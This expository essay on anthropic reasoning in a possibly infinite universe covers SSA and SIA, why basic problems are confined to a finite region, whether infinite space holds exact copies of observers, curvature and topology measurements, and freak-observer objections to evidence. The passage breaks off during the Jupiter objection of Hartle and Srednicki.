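# Anthropic reasoning in a possibly infinite universe: why single-copy problems are confined to a finite region, and how the choice of region changes the answer

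## What is a basic anthropic problem, and why is it limited to one region?

Anthropic reasoning deals with what observers can infer from their own existence and observations. A standard example starts from the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth. Does that show that it evolves easily on similar planets, or could it be so rare that Earth is the only case within billions of light-years?

Finding life on the one planet examined is not necessarily evidence that life arises easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). If a fishing net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of long fish is no evidence that the pond lacks short ones. Similarly, observers can only find themselves on planets where observers evolved. People would see a planet with life whether such planets were common or one in a trillion, so the observation does not favour either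 hypothesis. Bostrom added that this requires intelligent life to be likely to evolve somewhere under both hypotheses. If one hypothesis made it so improbable that the whole cosmos would probably have stayed empty, the existence of people would count against that hypothesis.

The proviso makes the answer depend on how much space there is. In a later chapter of the book, *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom cites the physicist Michael Hart's most optimistic estimate of the chance that the right molecules would collide by chance and form a short self-replicating strand of DNA, which is 1 in 10^3000. Both men allow that some unknown chemical pathway could improve those odds enormously. The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars. Even if every one of them had an Earth, life would be nearly impossible anywhere among them on Hart's figure, and the proviso would fail. In an infinite universe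 with infinitely many Earths, the proviso holds because life arises somewhere however long the odds.

### Bayes' rule, and two ways of counting oneself

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a comparison between two theories when evidence comes in. Its simplest form uses odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one theory was relative to the other before the evidence. The likelihood of a theory is the probability of the evidence if that theory is true, and the likelihood ratio is one theory's likelihood divided by the other's. Suppose someone takes a die at random from a drawer that holds a hundred fair dice and one trick die that always lands on six. The prior odds that it is the trick die are 1 to 100. The die then lands on six three times in a row. The trick die always does this, and a fair die does it once in 216 attempts on average, so the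 likelihood ratio is 216 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 216 to 100, or a little over 2 to 1, that it is the trick die.

Anthropic problems are difficult because the evidence is "I exist" or "I am on this planet", and it is far from obvious how probable that evidence is under a given theory. There are two competing rules for assigning this probability.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is the set from which you imagine yourself drawn, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could, for all you know, be you.

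Suppose two theories are equally likely at the outset. The world contains one observer in a sealed room on the first theory, and ten observers in ten sealed rooms that look the same from inside on the second. You wake in such a room. SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 for the second theory, because there are ten observers you might be. SSA leaves the odds even, because a randomly chosen observer is certain to be in a sealed room on either theory.

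Now a light comes on and you see the number 1 on the wall. If there is only one room, you were certain to see that number; if there are ten, a random occupant had one chance in ten of seeing it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 to 1 in favor of the smaller world. Under SSA, the odds move from even to 10 to 1 for the single observer. Under SIA, they start at 10 to 1 for the ten observers and become even. Bostrom works through a smaller case in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, where he sides with SSA. A machine tosses a coin and creates either one man with a black beard or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white, all in the dark. When the lights come on and you find that your beard is black, the probability that you are alone rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA and from 1/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

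Writers use "SIA" in two senses. Bostrom used it for an addition to SSA, the idea that your existence favours theories with many observers. The statistician Radford Neal accordingly writes "SSA+SIA" for the two together in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Most later writers call the combination SIA, which is the sense defined above.

The two rules also differ in how much the reference class matters, and Neal gives a short derivation of why. For a given theory, let C be the number of observers in the reference class and D the number of those who have exactly your data. Under SSA, the likelihood is D/C, the chance that a random member of the class has your data. Under SIA, you first multiply the theory's prior probability by C, so the combined factor is C × D/C = D. The choice of reference class then doesn't affect the result, as long as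 the class includes everyone who could have observed what you observed.

The ten-room example shows the effect if we add ninety people to both worlds, all living outside the rooms and aware of it. If the reference class includes only the people in rooms, SSA gives even odds as before. If it includes everybody, your chance of being in a room is 1 in 91 in the smaller world and 10 in 100 in the larger, so SSA now favours the larger by about 9 to 1. SIA gives 10 to 1 either way. Neal thinks this sensitivity is a fatal defect in SSA, because the choice of whom to include in the class is not a belief about the world. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a prior, on which reasonable people may differ.

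### Copies, and which problems are basic

"Somebody is in room 1" describes what the world contains, while "I am in room 1" also specifies which of its inhabitants is speaking. Philosophers use the term *indexical* for evidence about who, where or when one is.

In ordinary life the difference hardly matters, because a person's memories are detailed enough to single that person out. Neal's examples include hair colour, taste in music and an opinion of rice pudding. If exactly one person in the world has all your memories, then "someone with these memories exists" and "I exist" are much the same evidence. They differ as evidence when the world contains a *copy* of you, meaning another observer with exactly the same memories and evidence, so that neither of you can tell which of the two you are. An identical twin is not a copy, and neither is someone on a distant planet whose memories match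 yours except for one breakfast.

Stuart Armstrong uses this distinction to sort anthropic problems. In a *basic* problem, reasoners are certain which agent they are, so there is only one copy of them. Armstrong's *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* gives the more formal condition that at most one agent in each possible world has the reasoner's history.

The origin of life is a basic problem on this definition. So is the Great Filter, the hypothesis that almost no planet gets past some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars. People may be unsure how hard that step is, but they know which planet they are on. The Doomsday argument also qualifies. Its premise is that you are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. From this, SSA implies that the total number of humans is probably not vastly larger than that. Whether or not this inference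 is sound, it requires that you know your place in the order of births.

Armstrong's list also includes the Sailor's Child, which Neal introduced. A sailor visits two ports, and in each port a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. If it lands Heads, he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. If it lands Tails, he has two children, one with each woman. You are his child, you know all this, and you have never seen the guidebook. How likely is it that you are his only child? Your mother had a 1/2 chance of being chosen on Heads and was certain to have a child on Tails, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 for Tails and the probability of Heads is 1/3. The other child, if there is one, has a different mother and grew up in a different city, so the two of you are easy to tell apart.

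Sleeping Beauty, the most discussed problem in the field, is not basic because it can include two wakings with the same evidence. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. On Heads they wake her on Monday only. On Tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday, so she does not know which of the two wakings she is in. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give Heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

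Whether Sleeping Beauty involves copies depends on how exactly a copy must match. Neal argues that no two real wakings would match exactly, since a fly on the wall might crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. If a copy must match in every detail, then a realistic Sleeping Beauty has no copies, and Neal treats the problem as equivalent to the Sailor's Child, with the answer 1/3. Armstrong's exclusion therefore applies to the textbook version, in which the two days are indistinguishable.

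A problem can also stop being basic and become so again. In a variant that Armstrong uses, if the coin lands Tails, Beauty is duplicated overnight into two rooms, and each Beauty sees her room number only on Tuesday. There is one Beauty on Sunday, but after Tails there are two on Monday who cannot tell themselves apart. On Tuesday the room numbers distinguish them, and each is again the only person with her history. Whether a problem is basic depends on the evidence the reasoner has at the time. The size of the world matters so much because a copy with the same evidence, anywhere in it, is enough to make the problem no longer basic.

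Anthropic reasoning is simpler in basic problems. There, as Armstrong (2021) argued in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, SIA amounts to applying Bayes' rule to the fact that you exist.

### The argument for keeping basic problems local

The *observable universe* is the region from which light has had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago. Its radius is about 46 billion light-years, rather than 13.8 billion, because space expanded while the light was travelling. According to Neal, it contains roughly 10^11 galaxies of 10^11 stars each, which gives the 10^22 stars mentioned above.

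The edge of this region is only a limit on what people on Earth can see. Bostrom pictures what may lie beyond as an infinite rubber sheet with galaxies glued on like buttons. The sheet stretches over time, and if it is infinite now, it was infinite at every earlier moment too, however close together the buttons were.

If space goes on forever in this way, it very probably holds infinitely many exact copies of every person. There would then be no basic problems, because nobody could be sure which copy they were. Armstrong therefore restricts basic problems to the observable universe, or to some other region too small to be likely to contain duplicates. The argument rests on five premises.

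1. The universe is infinite, and chance plays enough of a part in it that anything with some fixed probability of happening in a finite region happens in infinitely many regions.
2. The existence of a person with exactly your memories has such a probability. Together with premise 1, this gives you infinitely many copies.
3. The simple rules for basic problems are reliable only when there is a single copy of the reasoner among the observers under consideration.
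4. The observable universe is very unlikely to contain two copies of anyone.
5. When the question concerns only the region, you may leave everything outside it out of the calculation, your copies included, and still get the right answer.

Premises 1 to 3 rule out a basic problem about the universe as a whole. Premise 4 makes the observable universe a suitable region. This premise looks safe, because Neal's deliberately generous count of all the observers who could ever have lived there is 10^42, which is negligible compared with the number of possible sets of human memories. It would hold just as well for a single galaxy or for a region trillions of times larger than the observable universe. The argument therefore shows that the region must be limited, but not where the limit lies. Hart's figure shows that the evidence life on Earth provides can depend on where that limit is.

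The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Armstrong introduces the restriction almost in passing, treating it as something the existence of copies forces on anyone who wants a basic problem. But needing tractable problems does not show that their answers are correct. The phrase "the observable universe" is also awkward, because each of your copies has an observable universe too, and from the inside it looks just like yours. Singling out one region as *this* one already uses indexical evidence, which the restriction was supposed to make harmless.

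Neal avoids copies differently. Armstrong accepts that the universe may be infinite and narrows the question, whereas Neal at first considers only theories on which the universe, however large, is too small for duplicates to be likely. Neal does this out of a general distrust of extreme assumptions, which tend to conflict unnoticed with everything else one believes. If everything is bound to happen someplace, Neal asks, "why strive for a good outcome here?" This approach doesn't need to assume that distant copies may be ignored, because such copies are unlikely to exist. However, Neal's results apply directly only if the universe really is that small, so using them in an infinite universe requires premise 5 or something very like it.

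## Does an infinite universe contain exact copies of us?

The case for confining basic problems to a limited region starts from the claim that an infinite universe holds infinitely many exact copies of every person. Infinity alone is not enough to produce them. The claim needs three assumptions:

1. Space is infinite.
2. Matter everywhere started from similar random conditions.
3. A finite region has only finitely many distinguishable states.

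Coin tosses show what each assumption contributes. A long series of fair tosses can be divided into blocks of ten. There are 1,024 possible blocks, so each block has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a particular pattern, such as ten heads. After 1,024 blocks, the chance that the pattern has appeared at least once is about 63%. After 10,000 blocks, the chance that it is still missing is about 1 in 17,500. If the tossing never ends, the pattern recurs infinitely often with probability one. The same is true of longer patterns, such as each of the roughly 10^301 possible blocks of a thousand tosses, though they take longer to recur on average.

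The guarantee of repetition depends on these assumptions. If the tossing stops, a long block may never repeat. If someone swaps the coin for a two-headed one after the first million tosses, the mixed blocks from the early part need not recur either. A pattern may also fail to recur if its chance of appearing falls quickly enough. If that chance is 1/4 in the next block, 1/8 in the one after that and so on, the expected number of further appearances is one half, even in an endless series. If a spinning pointer replaces the coin and its exact angle is recorded to unlimited precision, the probability that any angle ever repeats is zero, because there are more possible angles than spins.

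In the physical argument, the blocks are regions of space the size of the observable universe, and the pattern is everything that has happened in our own region.

### From similar planets to identical ones

The modern argument goes back to "Life in the infinite universe" (1979), by the cosmologist George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit. They assumed that the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, and therefore has infinitely many planets. They also assumed that DNA-based life, which exists on Earth, still has a probability above zero where conditions differ slightly from ours. Since DNA molecules cannot be arbitrarily long, only finitely many kinds of organism are possible, so each should occur infinitely often. Ellis and Brundrit stated clear reservations about this picture, as Soler Gil and Alfonseca acknowledge in their otherwise critical *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories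 in Space* (2013).

Ellis and Brundrit worked with classical physics, in which quantities vary continuously, like the angle of the pointer, so their argument supports planets with histories very similar to Earth's, but not exact repeats. They also had to assume that space is infinite. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin tried to fill both gaps.

They relied on quantum mechanics for the claim that the number of states is finite. In classical physics you can move a chair by a centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter and so on, so even one chair gives a room infinitely many possible states. Vilenkin later used this example in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011), explaining that quantum uncertainty makes positions that are too close together indistinguishable even in principle.

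To count the possible histories of a region, Garriga and Vilenkin divided its past into small cells of space and time. They then divided the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history is a list of the bin that each cell falls into. The cells and bins cannot be arbitrarily small, because histories that are too similar interfere with one another in the quantum sense and no longer count as separate possibilities. With N_c cells and N_b bins, the number of histories N is N_b multiplied by itself N_c times, or

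ln N = N_c × ln N_b

The smallest cells that make physical sense are about 10^-35 metres across. Our region's past contains about 10^244 of them, so ln N, where N is the number of histories, is at most roughly 10^244. Garriga and Vilenkin thought atom-sized cells were more realistic, and with these ln N is below 10^150. Either way, the number of histories is enormous but finite.

They gave two other arguments for the same conclusion. One relies on a conjecture that the entropy of a finite region has an upper limit, which also limits how many quantum states the region can have. The other concerns only what observers experience. If minds work like computers that take separate steps at a finite speed, and a region has the materials for only finitely many minds, then only finitely many sequences of thoughts can occur there. This last argument makes the weakest claim, but it is enough for anthropic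 reasoning, because a copy of you need not have every atom in the same place.

### Why space might be infinite and similar everywhere

Garriga and Vilenkin derived infinite space from *inflation*, a burst of rapid expansion that many cosmologists believe took place in the very early universe. In most models, inflation ends at different times in different places, but expansion creates inflating space faster than decay removes it, so inflation never stops completely. Each region where it has ended becomes an "island universe" with infinite space inside it, enough for infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe. Garriga and Vilenkin described their overall argument as "far from being a rigorous proof" but thought it made the conclusion rather plausible.

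Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* how an infinite space can form inside a finite one. In relativity, there is more than one way to divide spacetime into moments. The whole universe may have a finite volume at each moment of one "global" time. But if a moment instead consists of all the places in an island universe where the same time has passed since inflation ended there, its volume is infinite.

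Ellis and William Stoeger rejected this reasoning in *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation* (2010). They argued that an island universe has a finite boundary that expands forever, so its size tends towards infinity but is finite at any finite time. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark argued in *Born in an Infinite Universe* (2010) that infinite surfaces are a generic result of eternal inflation. Copies could exist even on Ellis and Stoeger's view. If an island universe grows without end and new galaxies keep forming at its edge, the number of regions that will ever exist has no limit. There would then still be a copy, though it might live in what Ellis and Stoeger would call the far future.

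The second assumption, that space has similar random conditions everywhere, is well supported within the observable universe. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) describes a test that places imaginary spheres at random and compares how much mass they contain. The mass varies by about as much as its average for spheres with a radius of about 30 million light-years, by around 1% at a billion light-years, and by about one part in 100,000 at scales close to the size of the observable universe. Inflation also supplies the randomness, because its quantum fluctuations would give every possible starting arrangement some probability.

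The idea that matter continues beyond the edge of the observable universe is an extrapolation. All matter could in principle form a single island in an otherwise empty infinite space, with no copies of us anywhere. Tegmark considers such models refuted, because the matter we can observe doesn't thin out anywhere and is more uniform at larger scales. These observations rule out an island smaller than the observable universe but don't strictly rule out one that ends a thousand times further away, although nothing in current physics suggests such an edge.

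### How far away is the nearest copy?

Tegmark crudely estimated that your nearest identical copy is about 10^(10^29) metres away. A sphere 100 light-years in radius identical to the one around Earth should lie about 10^(10^91) metres away, and a region identical to our entire observable universe should lie about 10^(10^115) metres away.

The last figure comes from counting possible arrangements of protons. About 10^115 protons could fit into the observable universe at temperatures below 100 million degrees. If each of these places is either full or empty, there are 2^(10^115) possible arrangements. You would expect to search about that many regions before finding a match, and the distance to it is roughly the cube root of the number of regions. At this scale, neither taking the cube root nor changing the unit of length affects the figure much. Converting metres to light-years, for example,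 subtracts only 16 from an exponent of about 10^115.

Tegmark added that your nearest copy is probably much closer than the first figure suggests. The estimate treats a person as one random arrangement of particles among all possible ones, but planet formation and evolution make people far more likely.

Neal began with biology instead. He looked for a lower limit on how large the universe must be to hold a duplicate, so he assumed that planets with life are common and that life on them is much like life on Earth. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. If 1% of them can vary and 1% of those variations have a noticeable effect, there are about 10^180,000 distinguishable human-like individuals. Memories add far more variety. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, and if each one with its connections stores a single bit, the number of possible sets of memories is

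2^(10^11) ≈ 10^(3×10^10)

Neal compared this with the 10^42 observers mentioned earlier, a count that assumes every star in the observable universe has an inhabited planet, with 10^10 observers alive at a time and 10^10 generations of them. The ratio of the two numbers means the universe would have to be about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can see before a duplicate of you became likely. This factor refers to volume, so the corresponding distance is around 10^(10^10) metres, much nearer than Tegmark's 10^(10^29) metres.

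These figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of a copy. Tegmark's largest distance is for a match of every particle in the observable universe, while Neal's is for a match of only a brain's contents. In an infinite universe, the definition changes how far away the nearest copy is, but copies exist under any definition that allows finitely many possibilities.

Neal's conclusion holds for the observable universe even if his inputs are far off. One bit per neuron is a guess, and people's memories are not independent, since those who grow up in the same town share many of them. But suppose a person's memories contain B bits that are purely a matter of chance. There are then 2^B possible sets of memories, and 2^140 is about 10^42, so if your memories hold much more than 140 random bits, you probably have no match among 10^42 observers. Making it unlikely that any two of those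 observers match takes about 280 bits, because there are so many pairs to compare. The order of a well-shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, so if every observer had memorised the order of two such packs, that alone would probably make them all different.

The conclusion fails only if we define "the same memories" very broadly, for example as being awake in a plain room and not knowing the day, or if someone deliberately makes duplicates in our own region.

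### Objections to infinite repetition

Soler Gil and Alfonseca criticise both versions of the argument. Against Ellis and Brundrit, they point out that the possible histories in classical physics form a larger infinity than the planets do, so every planet could have a different history. This is correct, and the pointer that never repeats an exact angle illustrates the same point.

They also argue that even near-matches have probability zero, because histories close to Earth's fill a finite volume in a space of possible histories whose total volume is infinite. But this treats equal volumes as equally probable, which no probability distribution can do over an infinite total volume. A person's possible wealth has no upper limit, for example, yet the chance that someone has less than a million dollars is not zero. Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that chaos drives apart any two histories that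 begin slightly differently. Chaos does make close matches extremely rare, but with infinitely many attempts they still occur if their probability is above zero.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca's criticism of Garriga and Vilenkin is stronger. Garriga and Vilenkin's argument depends on infinite space, a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics and a way of setting extreme gravity aside, and it fails if any of these is wrong. Gravity is the most difficult of the three, because counting the possible histories requires physical quantities to have limits, but matter inside a black hole could reach any density. Garriga and Vilenkin respond by grouping all densities above some threshold into one bin, since no observer could tell them apart. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that every history passed through such extreme conditions at the Big Bang, and that the expansion of space may keep adding new bins.

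Both replies are weaker than they look. Garriga and Vilenkin start their histories when the universe first became transparent, when our region was nearly featureless, and end them at the present. The number of bins could grow throughout that period and still be finite. But physicists have no established quantum theory of gravity, and without one nobody can prove that a finite region has finitely many states. This doubt applies more to duplicates of whole regions than to duplicates of people, because a brain's density is far below the densities at issue.

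Coule (2003), in *Is there paradox with infinite space?*, argues that lives are too complex to repeat. The example is a cellular automaton, a grid of coloured cells that change according to fixed rules. With ten colours and rules that act on blocks of a thousand cells, there are far more possible rule sets than quantum states of the observable universe. Someone could explore any of these rule sets, so Coule concludes that the number of states does not limit the variety of lives. But a person's memory of exploring one must fit into a brain, and Coule cites an estimate of about 10^(10^10) possible brain patterns. Two people with the same pattern have the same memories, regardless of how many other rule sets they could have explored.

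Another objection concerns the popular claim that everything possible happens somewhere. Rodney Holder showed in *The realization of infinitely many universes in cosmology* (2001) that in certain models with infinitely many universes, only a vanishingly small share of the possible universes above a given size can exist. This counts against explanations that require every possible universe to exist. The argument for copies requires only that one finite pattern, which we know to be possible, occurs again.

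Even if all three assumptions hold, they imply only that copies exist with probability one, which is slightly weaker than a guarantee, though the difference doesn't matter in practice. An endless series of fair coin tosses could come up heads every time, although the probability of this is zero. Similarly, Knobe and colleagues accept that an infinite universe could contain only finitely many regions with a given history, but they ignore the possibility because its probability is exactly zero.

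The assumptions are a much larger source of uncertainty. Someone who is 80% confident that all three are true can be only about 80% confident, from this argument alone, that copies exist. Vilenkin's phrase "inevitable conclusion", to which Soler Gil and Alfonseca object, is accurate only for someone who already accepts the assumptions.

### Can measurements show that space is infinite?

Astronomers can partly test the first assumption by measuring the curvature of space, which they express as a number called Ω_K. If space is flat, Ω_K is zero. If Ω_K is negative, space is *closed*, meaning that it curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and has a finite volume. If Ω_K is positive, space is *open*, with the kind of curvature found on a saddle.

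Most recent measurements are consistent with flat space, and *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) gives an overview of them. The main exception came from the Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Some of the Planck data, taken alone, favoured a closed universe by more than three standard deviations. Newer ground-based maps of the same light do not show this preference, and it disappears when analysts add other kinds of data to Planck's.

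The latest results lean slightly the other way, towards open space. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines the microwave background with distances from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies. It gives Ω_K as 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard deviations from the flat value of zero. In a flat universe, chance would produce a deviation that large about one time in twenty. The paper treats the result as consistent with flatness.

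Other analyses give similar figures. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) finds a deviation of 1.9 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the data used. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds 2.4, but less than 2 with a different treatment of the microwave background. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) uses a method that does not assume a particular model of the expansion and also mildly favours open space. These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be.

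A firm detection of closed space would show that the universe is finite, if the curvature is the same beyond the horizon. Evidence for flat or open space would not show that the universe is infinite, because that also depends on topology, which is how space connects up as a whole. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, took a flat or open universe to be infinite only "assuming the simplest topology". In some old video games, a character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left. The screen is flat, but the world is finite and has no edge. Three-dimensional space could work the same way.

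*The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls it a long-standing misconception that curvature settles whether space is infinite. Flat space has 18 possible topologies. Ten are finite in every direction, one is ordinary infinite space, and the other seven are finite in one or two directions and infinite in the rest, so they would still have room for copies. Open (negatively curved) space can also be finite.

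If space wrapped around on a small enough scale, light could reach us from the same object by several routes, and we would see it in several places. Cosmologists call the extra images "clones", but a clone of Earth would be Earth itself, seen by light that had travelled around the universe, and so not a copy in the anthropic sense.

The main search for wrapping uses the spherical shell from which the microwave background reaches us, about 91 billion light-years across. If the nearest clone of Earth were closer than that, its shell would intersect ours in a circle. We would see that circle in two parts of the sky, with matching patterns of warm and cool spots. Searches have found no such pairs, so the shortest route around the universe and back to us must be at least 98.5% of the shell's diameter. The Planck team raised this limit to about 103% for some topologies. The limit applies only to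 routes through our location, and Copi and colleagues note that routes elsewhere could be up to six times shorter in many of the flat topologies.

Future instruments will extend this range only a little. Copi and colleagues think that new satellite maps could detect clones at up to about 1.2 times the diameter of the shell. Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*, calculate that an ideal three-dimensional survey of matter could detect wrapping on scales up to 25% larger than is possible with the microwave background, at least for the two flat topologies they examined. Beyond that range, belief in infinite space has to come from theory. Knobe and colleagues defend this as ordinary science, since we test theories on the regions we can see and then accept what they imply about the rest. Inflation has passed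 many such tests, but physicists still dispute its prediction of infinite space.

A finite universe could also contain copies of us if it were large enough. A closed universe with Ω_K = −0.0001 fits the DESI and microwave background figure almost as well as a flat one does. It would have about 140,000 times the volume of the observable part and, on Neal's generous count, could hold about 10^47 observers, far too few for a duplicate. On Neal's figures, a closed universe large enough for duplicates would have an Ω_K that differed from zero only after about 20 billion decimal places, so no measurement could distinguish it from an infinite universe.

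## If every observation is made somewhere, how can any observation be evidence?

A universe that contains infinitely many copies of you also contains infinitely many people whose evidence is badly misleading. Bostrom called the most extreme of them *freak observers*. An evaporating black hole emits particles at random, and there is a tiny chance that they will form any particular object. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Werner Israel remarked that a black hole could emit a television set or Charles Darwin. It could also emit a brain with a vivid memory of reading a thermometer that never existed. Molecules in a gas cloud could collide and form such a brain too. If there are infinitely many black holes and gas clouds, brains like this exist with probability one.

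Bostrom asked how anyone could test a theory in a universe large enough for every possible human observation to occur. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic microwave background as about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose that, on a rival theory, the true temperature is 3.1 kelvin. Somebody would still measure 2.7 kelvin if the rival theory were true, because there would still be faulty instruments, hallucinating astronomers and brains that form by chance. "Somebody measured 2.7 kelvin" therefore has a probability of almost 1 on both theories, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the odds almost unchanged.

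This argument applies to every science, not just astronomy, so it would make every experiment worthless. Philosophers have long known that you can protect a theory from an awkward observation by changing some background assumption. This problem is worse, because the observation doesn't make the theory even slightly less probable. The argument also undermines itself, since the evidence for a very large universe would be as worthless as the rest. Bostrom concluded that the argument must describe our evidence wrongly.

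Assuming that your senses are reliable doesn't help, because random processes can produce whole environments as well as brains. Even if the cosmic background temperature is 3.1 kelvin almost everywhere, some astronomers live in a freak patch where it is 2.7 kelvin, and they measure it correctly.

### The probability of at least one

Suppose that each of N observers has an independent chance ε of making a certain observation. The chance that one of them fails to make it is 1 − ε, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − ε)^N. So

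P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

The expected number of observers who make the observation is Nε. When Nε is far below 1, the probability that at least one observer makes it is almost exactly Nε, so doubling the number of observers doubles the probability. The probability then rises more slowly, reaching about 63% when Nε is 1 and 99.995% when it is 10. However small ε is, the probability approaches one as N grows.

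Ordinary mistakes and fraud are enough to reach the flat part of the curve, even without freak observers. Neal pointed out that equipment failure, incompetence and fraud give almost any scientific result at least a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and that the observable universe may well have more than a billion inhabited planets. If astronomers on ten billion planets measure the background radiation, about ten of them should get a wildly mistaken answer. "Somebody measured 2.7 kelvin" is then nearly useless as evidence even within the observable universe. So we must make the evidence more specific as well as limit the region.

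### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal's rule, *Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (FNC), is to condition on the fact that someone exists with all your memories, and to ignore the further fact that this person is you. In his example, an experiment recruits between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. The subjects sit in separate rooms, and each flips a fair coin three times. You are a subject, you record heads, tails, tails (HTT), and you want to infer how many subjects there are.

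Suppose you take your evidence to be "somebody recorded HTT". Each subject has a 1/8 chance of getting this sequence, so with n subjects the probability that at least one gets it is 1 − (7/8)^n. That is 12.5% for one subject and 93% for twenty. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers the probability that there is only one subject from 0.05 to 0.0093 and raises the probability that there are twenty to 0.0690.

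Neal gives two reasons to distrust this answer. First, you were bound to record some sequence, so it shouldn't matter which one it was. Second, your being recruited at all should favour a large experiment more strongly than it does here.

FNC adds the rest of your memories. Let ε now be the tiny chance that a given subject shares them all. The chance that the subject also flips HTT is ε/8. Because this is so small, the chance that at least one of n subjects matches is almost exactly nε/8. The factor ε/8 is the same for every n and cancels, which leaves probabilities in proportion to n. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so

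P(N = n) = n/210

This gives 0.0048 for one subject and 0.0952 for twenty. The coin flips no longer affect the result, and an experiment with twenty subjects is twenty times as probable as one with a single subject because it had twenty times as many chances to include someone like you. The indexical evidence that *you* were recruited and *you* recorded HTT gives the same answer.

The two calculations use the same formula at different points on its curve. With twenty people and only eight possible sequences, "somebody recorded HTT" falls on the flat part. A full set of memories is so rare that it falls on the straight, rising part. If the subjects were exact duplicates until they flipped their coins, their other memories would add nothing, and FNC would again give the distrusted answer.

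The same approach works for freak observers. Suppose a given observer has a 1 in 10^100 chance of having all your memories, including a reading of 2.7 kelvin, if the true temperature is 2.7 kelvin. If it is 3.1 kelvin, the same memories also require a one in a billion mistake, so the chance is 1 in 10^109. The table gives the probability that someone with your memories exists.

| Number of observers | If the temperature is 2.7 K | If the temperature is 3.1 K | Likelihood ratio for 2.7 K |
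|---|---|---|---|
| 10^42 | 10^-58 | 10^-67 | 1 billion |
| 10^100 | 0.63 | 10^-9 | 630 million |
| 10^105 | about 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10^109 | about 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10^111 | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |

With 10^42 observers, Neal's generous count for the observable universe, the measurement counts fully as evidence. It becomes weaker evidence once copies of you are likely, and provides no evidence once the universe is so large that somebody probably has your memories by mistake. With realistic figures for human memory, the universe would have to be vastly larger than the observable universe for this to happen, but an infinite universe is large enough.

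Neal admits that universes made infinite by inflation are "a problem for FNC", because in them "someone with your memories exists with probability one". Conditioning on something that is certain on every theory doesn't change the theories' probabilities, so under FNC observations are no longer evidence for one theory over another. Neal's "interim solution" is to ignore infinity, since he doubts that it matters to questions about our own surroundings.

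### Counting yourself as a random observer

Bostrom's own solution works in a universe with copies. He changes the evidence from "somebody made this observation" to "*we* made this observation", and uses SSA to calculate its probability. On the 2.7 kelvin theory, nearly every astronomer who measures the background radiation finds 2.7 kelvin, whereas on the 3.1 kelvin theory, only observers who are deluded or in very unusual places do. If you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers, you are far more likely to find 2.7 kelvin on the first theory.

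Suppose God tosses a coin and creates three people in separate rooms. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on tails it is the other way round. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. The fact that somebody has a black beard is no evidence about the coin, because it is certain on both outcomes. But the fact that you have one is evidence. If you reason as though you were a random one of the three, your chance of a black beard is 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Bostrom adds that this doesn't require a "cosmic fortune wheel" that assigns souls to bodies. The probabilities describe what you should believe, given what you don't know.

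The solution requires a reference class that includes people with different evidence from yours. If the class contained only people who had found 2.7 kelvin, everyone in it would have found 2.7 kelvin on either theory, and the likelihood ratio would be 1 again. The solution also requires a finite number of observers, because a share of infinitely many observers is undefined until somebody specifies an order in which to count them.

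Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, combine this approach with Neal's. They multiply the probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers picks out that person. With M observers, the two factors are about Mε and 1/M, so M cancels and the product is about ε. A large population therefore doesn't make an observation useless as evidence. The second factor brings back the need to choose a reference class, but they argue that the choice doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question.

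### The objection from Jupiter

The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, rejected treating ourselves as a random draw. They imagined two theories. On one, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, and on the other, Jupiter is empty. If you reason as though you were a random intelligent being in the solar system, you would probably be a Jovian on the first theory. Being human would then give you strong evidence, without looking at Jupiter, that it is empty.

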